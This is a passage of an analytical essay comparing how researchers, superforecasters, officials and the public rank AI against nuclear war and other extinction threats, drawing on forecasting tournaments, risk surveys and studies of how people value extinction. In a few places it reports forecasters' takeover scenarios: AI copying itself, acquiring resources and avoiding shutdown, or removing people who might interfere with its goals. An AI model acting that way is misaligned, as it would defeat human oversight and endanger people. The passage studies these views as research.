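The groups expect AI to become dangerous at different times, and AI's rank can depend heavily on the period people are asked about. Asking everyone about the same period would bring officials and executives much closer to existential-risk researchers, but it would do little to close the gap between those researchers and the public or the superforecasters.

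### Two years or ten

The clearest evidence comes from the World Economic Forum's Global Risks Perception Survey, because it covers the same 33 risks over both the next two years and the next ten. Between 12 August and 22 September 2025, the Forum collected 1,302 usable responses from people in business, government, academia, international organisations and civil society. Of these respondents, 1,105 rated the likely impact of at least some of the risks over each period on a scale from 1 to 7. The Forum then ranked the risks by average score.

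| Risk | Place over two years | Place over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Geoeconomic confrontation | 1 | 19 |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 2 | 4 |
| Societal polarisation | 3 | 9 |
| Extreme weather events | 4 | 1 |
| Critical change to Earth systems | 24 | 3 |
| Biodiversity loss and ecosystem collapse | 26 | 2 |
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 30 | 5 |

AI rose 25 places when only the period changed, from two years to ten. But biodiversity loss rose 24 places and critical change to Earth systems rose 21, so slow-moving threats in general ranked higher over the longer period. Over ten years, AI ranks above geoeconomic confrontation (the use of tariffs, sanctions and the like as weapons) and above armed conflict between states, which was fifth over two years. It still ranks below extreme weather and biodiversity loss, which lead the ten-year list.

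The World Economic Forum's respondents do seem to expect the harm from AI to grow, since the Forum names AI among the risks whose severity scores increase most between the two periods. The jump of 25 places is weaker evidence, because many of the averages may be close together.

The Forum suggests that AI may have ranked 30th over two years because respondents think the harm is still distant, or because they see it as part of more immediate risks, such as armed conflict and misinformation. Distance is a less convincing explanation because AI came eighth when the same survey asked respondents to choose the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026. If distance alone explained the 30th place, AI should have ranked at least as low for a single year.

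The difference is probably due to method, as the difference between the UN's and AXA's rankings may be. Only 4% of respondents, about 50 people, chose AI for 2026, which was enough for eighth place. The difference in method doesn't affect the comparison between the two-year and ten-year results, because respondents used the same scale for both.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven people worried about AI

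In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI and asked them to work out why, whereas the Forum's respondents did not have to defend their answers. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) calls this an adversarial collaboration, meaning that opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds.

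The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists from the 2022 tournament, all of whom had put the chance of extinction by AI below 1%. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. The organisers expected each of them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%, and found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

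The study lasted eight weeks. The sceptics read the main arguments for worrying about AI and could question specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Participants argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

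The organisers defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. At the start, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause one by 2100 was 0.10%, and the concerned group's was 25%. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%.

The debate contributed little even to this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so a simple misunderstanding probably does not explain why they still disagreed.

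Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The best one for reducing disagreement was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair from opposite groups, the answer would be expected to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Much of the narrowing would come from the concerned participant becoming less worried if testers did not find these abilities.

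Each group would learn most from seeing people like themselves change their minds. For the sceptics, those people were superforecasters, and for the concerned group, they were researchers who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. If those researchers halved their estimates of the danger, the median sceptic's estimate would not change.

*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) later reported the study in the journal *Risk Analysis*. The study was small, and the organisers chose participants because they disagreed, so its medians don't represent specialists or superforecasters as a whole. It is more useful for showing what the disagreement is about.

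### The next thousand years

The two groups' estimates were much closer when the organisers asked about a longer period and a wider range of bad outcomes. The outcomes were extinction caused by AI, a halving of the human population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale. The table gives the median estimates. Because they are medians, the figures for each period don't sum exactly to the totals.

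| When a bad outcome from AI happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time up to 3023 | 40% | 30% |

The concerned group expected any great harm from AI to come this century, while the sceptics thought most of the danger would come later. The organisers also asked when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, although three of the 11 sceptics answered "never". Some participants added that such a change would not necessarily be bad.

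These answers suggest that the sceptics mostly disagree about speed. One said he would see the risk very differently if the question were about the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. He expected it to take a long time to build AI more capable than people, more time for its goals to go wrong, and another long time for it to kill everyone.

The two groups nearly agreed, however, on the chance of "powerful AI" by 2100, meaning a system that does better than humans at mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The sceptics put it at 90% and the concerned group at 88%. Rosenberg and colleagues asked how such a system could exist for centuries without taking over. The sceptics answered that some important tasks would still need people, as with self-driving cars, and that robots would improve more slowly than software. They also saw about a 20% chance that people would develop powerful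 AI but not deploy it widely by 2100, compared with the concerned group's 4%.

### How much of the disagreement is about speed?

The thousand-year question changed both the period and the outcome, but the figures for 2100 help to separate the two effects. The concerned group's final estimate for an existential catastrophe by 2100 was more than 160 times the sceptics'. Its estimate for the wider set of bad outcomes by the same date was less than five times as high as theirs. Extending the period to a thousand years reduced the ratio to 1.3. In relative terms, changing the outcome narrowed the gap between the groups more than changing the period did.

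The comparison is different in percentage points. The gap was about 20 points for an existential catastrophe by 2100, 27 points for the wider set of outcomes by 2100 and 10 points over a thousand years, so it narrowed only over the longer period. The difference in points might matter most to someone deciding how worried to be, but the ratio matters more for AI's rank among threats.

A rough calculation also suggests that speed is only part of the disagreement. Suppose the yearly chance of AI displacing humans is constant, and the cumulative chance reaches 50% by 2450, the sceptics' median date. The chance of it happening by 2100 is then about 12%. The sceptics' 0.12% for an existential catastrophe would therefore imply about a 1% chance of catastrophe if AI does displace humans by 2100. The concerned group's 20% implies a 20% chance if they are certain that AI will displace humans by then,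 and a higher chance if they aren't. That leaves at least a twentyfold difference that speed doesn't explain.

The sceptics may well expect the yearly chance to start low and grow, which would make 12% too high. But speed would explain the whole gap only if they put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 0.6% or less, which is very low for people who think powerful AI is 90% likely by then.

The rest of the disagreement concerns what goals AI systems would have and what they could do. The concerned group put the chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100 at 12%, and the sceptics put it at 0.02%. Concerned participants argued that almost any goal would give a system reasons to acquire resources and remove people who might interfere. Sceptics replied that most possible goals don't require killing anyone, that violence has drawbacks, and that there was little evidence for these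 arguments. However, the sceptics gave a higher chance than the concerned group, 4% against 2%, that people's misuse of AI would cause a large drop in well-being by 2100.

Both groups could also learn that AI was developing very quickly and still disagree about the risk, which suggests that speed is not the main issue. The concerned group's median chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070 was 43%, and the sceptics' was 2%. Of the 22 participants, ten said such growth would raise their estimate of the risk, eight said it would lower it and four said it would make no difference. Those who would worry less reasoned that people could probably control an AI that produced so much wealth for them.

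The Forecasting Research Institute believes the two groups also started from different assumptions about the world. Sceptics thought it usually changes slowly. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of humans had led to the extinction of many large mammals, and expected a more intelligent species to be just as dangerous to humans. Agreeing on a date would not resolve this disagreement.

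### When do people expect very capable AI?

Expectations have changed since 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on an April and May 2026 survey of AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists, so most of the experts were probably not existential-risk researchers. The Institute asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined more strictly than in the 2022 tournament. A system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as a person.

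Experts and superforecasters both gave a median 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Combined with the 80% estimate, the experts' dates imply about a 40% chance by 2050.

In 2022, many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was hype. By 2026, they expected AGI slightly sooner than the experts did. The Institute did not repeat the extinction question in this part of the survey, so it is unknown how much the two groups now disagree about extinction. If they still disagree as much as the tournament's participants did, different expectations about when AGI will arrive can't be the reason.

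These dates may be too late. The panel also forecast the longest software task that an AI system would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model.

The Institute also surveyed about 1,400 members of the American public, weighted to match the population. Many had taken part in earlier research and may follow AI more closely than most people do. They were asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success, but not when AGI would arrive. The public's median answer was 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters.

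### Does the public expect milder harm sooner?

People might expect AI to cause harm soon but still rank it low because they expect the harm to be ordinary, such as lost jobs and fake videos. They would then disagree with existential-risk researchers mainly about what the harm will be, rather than when it will come.

The answers from the Institute's panel support only part of this idea. The public expected AI to become capable of long software tasks later than the other groups did, and expected it to matter less. The Institute asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are level 7 and electricity is level 8. The average forecast was 7.25 for the public and 8.06 for the experts (counting only experts who had also answered in 2025). Yet the public was less hopeful about the effects. Among the public, 42% expected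 AI's overall impact on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts and about 70% of superforecasters.

Predicting when AI will handle software tasks is different from predicting when it will cause harm, so Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll on extinction is more direct evidence. In that poll, 9% thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty. So more than half of those who took the danger seriously over fifty years apparently did not expect it within ten. People seem to expect ordinary harm from AI soon and extinction later, if at all. In AXA's survey, two-thirds of the public already felt vulnerable to AI in daily life.

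### AI's rank over ten years and over a century

Existential-risk researchers would probably rank AI above nuclear war even on a ten-year list. In the tournament, specialists put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3% for AI and 0.55% for nuclear war. If the risk from nuclear war is the same every year, about an eighth of it, or 0.07%, falls in the first ten years. AI would rank below nuclear war for that decade only if less than about a fortieth of AI's risk fell in it. The 2026 panel's experts thought that if AGI arrived this century, it had a one in four chance of arriving by 2039. Even if catastrophes usually came years after AGI, a fortieth would be a low estimate of the first decade's share. Ord thinks AI is a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war, so by his estimates the share would have to be below a thousandth.

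The period matters much more to people who think AI and nuclear war are about equally dangerous. The college graduates in the tournament's public survey gave each a 2% chance of causing extinction by 2100. On the same assumption about nuclear war, AI would rank below it over ten years if less than an eighth of AI's risk came in that decade. Someone who expects AI to take over in 2450 would rank it near the bottom over the next ten years but could still rank it first over the next thousand.

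A longer horizon should therefore raise AI's rank most among people who think it could become very dangerous but not soon. Many of the Forum's respondents seem to think this. Extending the horizon from two years to ten closed most of the gap between their ranking and the researchers', leaving three environmental risks and misinformation above AI. In AXA's 2026 survey, which also covered the next five to ten years, the experts ranked AI first, up from fourth in 2025. Neither group rated risks over the whole century, and both rated harm in general, so these rankings may still not reflect disagreement about extinction.

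Even when asked about the next 100 years, only 9% of the British public in 2024 named AI among the most likely causes of extinction. The tournament's superforecasters and specialists both estimated risks up to 2100, but the superforecasters' estimates for AI were about eight times lower.

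## Do they disagree about how bad it would be?

Two people can agree on how likely each disaster is and when it might happen, and still rank the threats differently because one of them thinks extinction is far worse than a disaster that leaves survivors. The superforecasters' estimates show that this can change which threat ranks first. They thought nuclear war was the threat most likely to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI was the most likely to kill everybody.

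### A tenth of humanity or all of it

Participants in the forecasting tournament estimated the chance of both outcomes by 2100. The table gives their median estimates for three threats. The figures on AI and nuclear war come from the Forecasting Research Institute, and those on engineered pathogens come from *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* by Williams. "Catastrophe" means that more than 10% of humans die within five years.

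| Threat | Specialists, catastrophe | Specialists, extinction | Superforecasters, catastrophe | Superforecasters, extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12% | 3% | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war | 8% | 0.55% | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3% | 1% | 0.8% | 0.01% |

The specialists put AI first at both thresholds, but nuclear war and engineered pathogens change places below it.

The order changes because some catastrophes are more likely than others to end in extinction. Dividing the superforecasters' median for extinction by their median for catastrophe suggests that about 18% of AI catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with 2% of nuclear ones. For specialists, the shares are 25% and 7%. The two groups differ most over engineered pathogens. The specialists' medians imply that a third of these catastrophes would end in extinction, while the superforecasters' medians imply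 about one in eighty.

About 30 AI specialists, 13 nuclear specialists and seven specialists in biological risk each judged their own subject. The organisers kept the worst pathogen scenarios out of the main tournament because they feared participants would write down dangerous ideas. They asked about those scenarios in a separate survey, without discussion. Engineered pathogens rank second for extinction because of those seven biological specialists' estimates. When Williams treats all the tournament's specialists as one group, biological threats rank last at both thresholds.

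### How much worse would extinction have to be?

A simple score combines the two thresholds by counting a catastrophe that humanity survives as 1 and extinction as *k*. If *C* is the probability of a catastrophe and *E* is the probability of extinction, a threat's score is (*C* − *E*) + *kE*. Subtracting *E* from *C* avoids counting extinction twice, since every extinction is also a catastrophe.

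The superforecasters' medians, in percentage points, give AI a score of 1.75 + 0.38*k* and nuclear war a score of 3.926 + 0.074*k*. The scores are equal when *k* is about 7.1 (2.176 / 0.306). A superforecaster with these estimates should therefore rank nuclear war first if extinction is five times as bad as a catastrophe with survivors, and AI first if it is ten times as bad.

The specialists' medians give AI the highest score for any positive *k*, so specialists don't need unusual values to rank it first. Their values do affect which threat ranks second, because engineered pathogens overtake nuclear war when *k* exceeds about 12.

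If only the deaths of people alive at the time counted, *k* would lie between 1 and 10, because extinction kills everyone and a lesser catastrophe kills between 10% and nearly 100% of people. It would exceed 7.1 only if the typical catastrophe killed less than about 14% of humanity. A nuclear war followed by famine could kill far more than that. If it killed five billion of eight billion people, extinction would be 1.6 times as bad, and nuclear war would still rank well above AI on the superforecasters' estimates.

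This calculation is rough. Subtracting one median from another doesn't give the median of the differences, because the superforecaster with the middle estimate for catastrophe may not have the middle estimate for extinction. The result is also sensitive to small changes in *E*. The 16 superforecasters who were best at predicting other people's forecasts put extinction by AI at 0.088% and catastrophe at 1.82%. Comparing these figures with the whole group's estimates for nuclear war raises the break-even *k* to nearly 160. Track records don't show whose estimates to use, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between accuracy on short-run questions and beliefs about existential risk.

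The break-even also depends on the time horizon. Using the superforecasters' median forecasts for 2050, it is 56. In their forecasts for 2030, nuclear war leads at both thresholds, so AI can't overtake it. Even the specialists gave AI and nuclear war the same chance of causing extinction by 2030, 0.02%, and thought nuclear war about three times as likely to cause a catastrophe. Spreading their estimates for 2100 evenly over the century would therefore make AI look more dangerous in the near term than they thought it was. However, they made these forecasts just before the release of ChatGPT and might answer differently now.

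### Would anyone survive a nuclear war?

Some disagreements about severity are disagreements about what would happen. Nuclear war is the clearest case, because specialists and superforecasters differ more as the outcome gets worse. Specialists gave a 4.5% chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than a thousand people by 2030, and superforecasters gave 4%, though only four nuclear specialists answered. The specialists' estimate was twice the superforecasters' for a catastrophe by 2100 and more than seven times as high for extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the groups may disagree more about nuclear winter than about the chance of a nuclear conflict.

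Forecasters had little evidence about nuclear winter. Nobody has tested the models of it, and their results depend on how many weapons explode, where, and in which season. Some forecasters doubted that soot from volcanoes behaves like soot from burning cities. Some thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that even a global war would. Those who gave low estimates of extinction risk pointed out that most targets are in the northern hemisphere and that people live on remote Pacific islands and the Arctic tundra.

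The public seems to expect fewer survivors. In the survey of college graduates that accompanied the tournament, the median chance was 10% for a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 and 2% for extinction by nuclear war. By these figures, a fifth of nuclear catastrophes would kill everyone, about ten times the superforecasters' share. The graduates answered in percentages, which tends to raise estimates of very unlikely events, so the true difference may be smaller. But if many people do believe that nuclear war would end humanity, that would explain why they rank it first among extinction threats.

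### Parfit's comparison

Existential-risk researchers often set *k* far above 10. The usual argument comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared three outcomes in *Reasons and Persons* (1984): peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the second and third outcomes was much greater than the difference between the first and second. He expected most people to think the opposite, since a war that kills 99% of people already causes almost all the deaths.

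His reason was that the surviving 1% could rebuild and humanity might then last for a very long time, whereas extinction would prevent all those future lives. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) cites Bostrom's conservative estimate that humanity's future could contain at least 10^16 human lives of normal length, more than a million times the number of people alive today. If each of those lives matters as much as a present one, *k* is more than a million, and catastrophes with survivors hardly affect the ranking. The superforecasters' own medians would then make AI about five times as important as nuclear war.

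The argument holds only if the future would be long and, on the whole, good, and if survivors would recover from a lesser catastrophe. It also depends on counting it as a loss when happy people never come into existence, even though nobody is there to miss the life they would have had.

Many people reject the last premise. Some think we ought to make existing people happy but have no reason to create more happy people, and some ethical theories treat extinction as bad only because of the suffering it involves. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, also object that if *k* is in the millions, the argument implies that governments should impose extreme sacrifices on people alive today for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction. They think voters would never accept this, so democratic governments can't base their policy on the argument.

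A defender of Parfit could reply that voters may be wrong. But the premise that survivors would recover is a problem even for someone who shares his values. If survivors never rebuilt, the long future would still be lost. Using the superforecasters' medians, nuclear war would outrank AI, however large *k* was, if this happened in more than 14% of the catastrophes with survivors. Ord doubts that a nuclear war would permanently end civilisation. An AI catastrophe with survivors might be harder to recover from than a war, since the AI system could still be in control, and that would support ranking AI first. Deciding how much to value future people can't settle whether survivors would rebuild, which is a question about history, farming and machines.

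AI can still matter to people who reject Parfit's conclusion. Shulman and Thornley count only people alive today and define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion. They use Ord's estimates of 10% for AI and 3% for engineered pandemics, and add his estimate of about 5% for a full-scale nuclear war in the next hundred years, which they assume would kill enough people to qualify. The combined risk is about 17% over the century. If that risk is spread evenly over the century, an American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

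Ord's ranking also depends heavily on severity. He thinks an existential catastrophe from AI is a hundred times as likely as one from nuclear war, but only twice as likely as a full-scale nuclear war. Someone who accepted his probabilities but cared only about people alive today would rank the two threats close together. They might even rank nuclear war first, because some of the AI catastrophes Ord counts would take away humanity's future without killing billions of people.

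### Does the public agree with Parfit?

Schubert and colleagues put Parfit's question to the public. Their main change was to have the lesser catastrophe kill 80% of people instead of 99%, so that recovery would seem more plausible. Participants first ranked no catastrophe, the 80% catastrophe and extinction from best to worst. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said whether the difference in badness was greater between the first two outcomes or the last two. The researchers counted those who chose the last two as finding extinction "uniquely bad."

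They gave other participants altered versions of the question. In one, zebras died instead of people. In another, people became sterile instead of dying. A third included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, and in a fourth, the future would be very long and happy if anyone survived. The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
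|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Reminder of the future | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Happy future promised | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The gap in the first row is the best evidence that existential-risk researchers and the public judge severity differently, but it probably overstates the difference. The last column covers people recruited through an effective altruism newsletter and social media groups who named existential risk as their most important cause. Only 28 of them answered the original question. People who don't find extinction uniquely bad have less reason to choose that cause, so a high figure was almost guaranteed.

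Schubert and colleagues think most people focus on the victims and forget the future. The zebra results support this idea, because people presumably feel less for a dying zebra and can think more about the species. The sterility version gave weaker support, since the rise in the American sample could have been due to chance. A one-paragraph reminder about the future doubled the share who agreed with Parfit in both countries, which suggests that much of the gap exists because people don't think about the future. But half of the British participants and most of the Americans still disagreed with him after the reminder. They may have a different view of how much future people matter, or they may not expect the future to be very good. In a separate American study, participants expected the future to be only slightly better than the present if humanity survived, and those who expected a better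 future also thought extinction was worse.

The experiments can't show what the public's *k* is. Participants who chose the step from 80% to 100% think extinction is more than twice as bad as losing 80% of humanity, but they could think it is three times as bad or a million times as bad. The majority's answer also doesn't settle whether nuclear war or AI should come first on the superforecasters' estimates. If losing 80% is eight times as bad as losing 10%, someone in the majority could think extinction is up to 16 times as bad as losing 10%, a range that includes the break-even of 7.1.

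### Extinction against everyday problems

Coleman and colleagues asked people how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China. The same people put the actual chance at 5% in the United States and 15% in China. So they thought the danger was real, but far too small to be the highest priority.

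It is hard to arrive at such a high requirement by counting deaths. A 30% chance of eight billion people dying amounts to 2.4 billion expected deaths, even without counting future lives, and very few social problems come close to that.

The researchers then tried to change people's minds. They asked one group to think first about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million. This lowered the median likelihood of extinction they required from 20% to 9.5%. But participants' preferences barely changed when they chose between preventing extinction and funding things such as healthcare and education. In another study, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of an event by the size of its consequences. Their priorities didn't change either, but their estimates of the chance of extinction fell from 12% to 5%, perhaps because they had thought harder about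 small probabilities.

Coleman and colleagues conclude that people's priorities may be fairly fixed and may not follow from their stated beliefs about probability and harm. Some participants may also have cared more about relieving suffering now, or doubted that anyone could find a way to reduce the risk. These studies compared extinction with problems like homelessness, so they don't show whether people would rather prevent an AI disaster or a nuclear war.

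### Dread, control and fairness

Psychologists have long known that lay people judge risks by more than the number of deaths. In the 1970s Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked several groups to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) reviews the results. Members of the League of Women Voters and college students put nuclear power first, while a panel of risk professionals put it twentieth. The professionals' rankings closely followed annual deaths. Lay people could estimate those deaths fairly well when asked, but their judgements of risk also depended on other things.

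Slovic found that many features of a risk go together. People see a risk as greater when they dread it, when they can't control it, when it could kill many people at once, and when the people in danger aren't the ones who benefit. A separate group of features concerns how new and poorly understood the risk is. People may therefore give more weight to a death in a nuclear accident than to a driver's death in a car crash. This need not be a mistake. Someone who objects to a factory poisoning its neighbours for profit may understand the death toll and be objecting to the unfairness.

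The public ranks AI low among extinction threats, even though Slovic's account would lead us to expect a high place for it as well as for nuclear war, an obvious candidate for dread. AI is new, poorly understood and hard for ordinary people to control. Its usefulness may explain part of the low ranking, because psychologists have found that people tend to see useful technologies as safer, whereas nuclear war has no benefits to weigh against the danger.

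In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) applied the same approach to AI. Each of 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts rated 15 of 71 things that AI might do. The experts thought these developments more likely than the public did, but less risky and more beneficial. They also gave risk less weight relative to benefit when judging whether a development was good overall. The groups agreed fairly well about medical diagnosis and criminal misuse, and less well about AI deciding court cases or making political decisions, where fairness and control matter a great deal.

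This is the older pattern, in which people who know a technology worry less about it than the public does. Existential-risk researchers don't fit this pattern, but most of Brauner and colleagues' experts were specialists in other fields.

### The EPA's rankings in 1987

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found a similar gap when it compared its own experts with the public. For *Unfinished Business* (1987), about 75 of the agency's managers and specialists ranked 31 environmental problems separately for cancer, other harm to health, damage to nature, and damage to things like property. They did not combine these rankings into one list, so a problem could be near the top for one kind of harm and near the bottom for another.

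The staff then compared their judgements with opinion polls. The public was most worried about hazardous waste, which the staff mostly rated as a medium or low risk. The staff were more worried than the public about global warming and indoor radon, a natural radioactive gas that can cause lung cancer. The EPA's priorities matched public opinion better than they matched its staff's estimates of risk.

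Some of this gap was about facts, since many homeowners had never heard of radon. But the staff had also deliberately left out whether people accept a risk voluntarily, whether it is familiar, and whether it falls on them fairly. A company that dumps chemicals near a town has wronged the people who live there, while radon seeps into basements naturally. Two people could agree on how many cancers each causes and still disagree about which the government should deal with first.

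The comparison gives reason not to assume that the specialists' list is correct and the public's is a distorted version of it, but it does not prove that the public is right either. In 1987, the staff gave more weight than the public did to global warming, a danger that most people came to take seriously only later.

### Facts and values

One way to tell a disagreement about facts from one about values is to imagine both people reading an accurate history of what happens after each disaster. If they would then agree on the ranking, they had disagreed about facts, such as how many people survive a nuclear winter, whether the survivors rebuild, or how good life is a thousand years later. If they would still disagree, they disagree about values, and might differ over whether it matters that people are never born or whether an imposed death is worse than a chosen risk.

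By this test, the tournament's specialists and superforecasters disagree mostly about facts, because both groups were estimating the chance of the same defined outcomes. Ord and someone who accepts his probabilities but counts only present people differ only in values. The public and existential-risk researchers disagree about both facts and values. A reminder about the future changed some people's answers but left many unchanged, and people also seem to expect fewer survivors of a nuclear war than forecasters do.

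However, values can't explain why AI ranks low in the extinction polls. Those polls ask what is most likely to cause human extinction, so the outcome is the same for every threat, and how bad respondents think extinction would be doesn't affect the ranking. How people value the future can affect the ranking only when the question leaves the outcome open, as AXA's and the UN's surveys did. In those surveys, a respondent who cared only about people alive today would have had good reason to rank a probable war above an improbable extinction, and so would one who thought the extinction would never happen.

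## Do they mean the same thing by AI risk?

If a survey doesn't specify what AI might do, two people who both rank it first may fear very different things. Some respondents think of losing control of AI. Others think of terrorists using it to design weapons, criminals using it to break into computer systems, employers replacing their staff, biased decisions, misused personal data, misinformation, or a few companies and governments gaining enormous power. Loss of control could end humanity, whereas biased decisions could ruin many lives but could hardly kill everyone.

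### The wording of the AI entry

Three international surveys describe AI risk in terms broad enough to cover both mass redundancies and human extinction, but none mentions extinction explicitly. The World Economic Forum asks about "adverse outcomes of AI technologies", the United Nations about "negative outcomes of AI and frontier technologies", and AXA about "artificial intelligence and big data".

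The surveys' general instructions don't narrow the meaning of "AI risk" much. The World Economic Forum defines a global risk as something that "would negatively impact a significant proportion of global GDP, population or natural resources". The UN asked about harm to a substantial portion of humanity, and AXA asked about the impact on society. Extinction fits all three descriptions, but a deep recession caused by automation probably would too. A respondent can therefore give AI a high score without considering extinction, and readers can't tell from the score whether they did.

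Two of the entries also cover things other than AI. The UN's covers every frontier technology, so people worried about some other new invention could choose it. The World Economic Forum lists "adverse outcomes of frontier technologies" separately. AXA's includes big data, so someone who dislikes how much companies know about their customers could choose it without thinking about AI.

### Why people choose AI

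AXA asked the people who chose AI what worried them about it. In 2026, 34% of the experts and 34% of the public named human rights, bias and the misuse of data, according to Infobae. Jobs came next, named by 28% of the experts and 30% of the public. The third concern was the "black box" effect, meaning that nobody can explain how an AI system reached its decision. People under 35 put jobs first, according to L'ADN.

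AXA's experts and the public gave such similar answers that they seem to mean much the same thing by AI risk. Different meanings therefore can't explain much of the remaining difference between their rankings. The answers also fit the entry's name, since one would expect people to mention misuse of data when a question is partly about big data.

A year earlier, in AXA's 2025 survey, the reasons looked closer to those of existential-risk researchers. The most common was "Emergence of advanced AI threatening human interests and violating human rights policies", which 43% of the experts and 50% of the public chose. But this option combines two fears, so people who expected AI to overthrow humanity and people worried about facial recognition could both have chosen it. Among the experts, 24% chose the black box effect and 23% chose the lack of uniform regulation.

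Ipsos probably changed the options between 2025 and 2026, so the two years' figures are hard to compare. Jobs were not among the experts' top three reasons in 2025 but came second in 2026. The leading reason fell from 43% to 34%, but press accounts of the 2026 results describe it in terms of rights, bias and data, without mentioning advanced AI, so the drop doesn't show that experts became less afraid of advanced AI.

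Companies' plans also suggest that business leaders mean something more ordinary than extinction. Allianz Commercial (2026) describes firms improving their oversight of AI, training employees to use it responsibly, and planning for failures or misuse. These measures suit problems such as a biased hiring tool or a data leak.

Public First's respondents gave a different mix of reasons. GZERO Media lists job losses, loss of human control over advanced AI and misuse by bad actors among the most common fears. Many respondents described AI that "takes control". GZERO gives no percentages, so loss of control may have been close behind job losses or far behind. Its place on the list is still evidence that ordinary people don't think only about their jobs.

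### What 272 AI experts consider most severe

When AI experts compare different dangers of AI, their list is quite unlike that of AXA's respondents. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. They give anonymous ratings and reasons, see the other experts' answers, and can change their own. In late 2025, 272 experts from many countries rated 24 types of risk over three rounds. These types came from an earlier review, which found 1,725 risks in 74 existing frameworks and sorted most of them into the 24 types.

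The experts estimated how likely each risk was to cause each of five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, by late 2030. They first assumed that governments and organisations would carry on as they were, without adding new safeguards against AI. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophic harm | 95% interval for the average chance |
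|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI "race") | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The order within the table means very little, because only 0.05 points separate the first risk from the fifth and their intervals overlap. The intervals show only the uncertainty in the panel's average, not how far individual experts disagreed. The experts typically gave substantial probability both to catastrophe and to the middle levels of harm. Saeri and colleagues interpret this as uncertainty about how large the harm would be rather than whether it would happen.

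The threshold for "catastrophic" is also much lower here than in the forecasting tournament. An event qualifies if it causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as democracy. The tournament's threshold was the death of a tenth of humanity, about 800 times as many people. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005. An expert who gave weapons and cyberattacks a 20% chance of catastrophe may have been expecting an expensive series of computer attacks. The researchers warn that experts may have focused on one kind of harm, and that the harms set as thresholds may not be equally bad.

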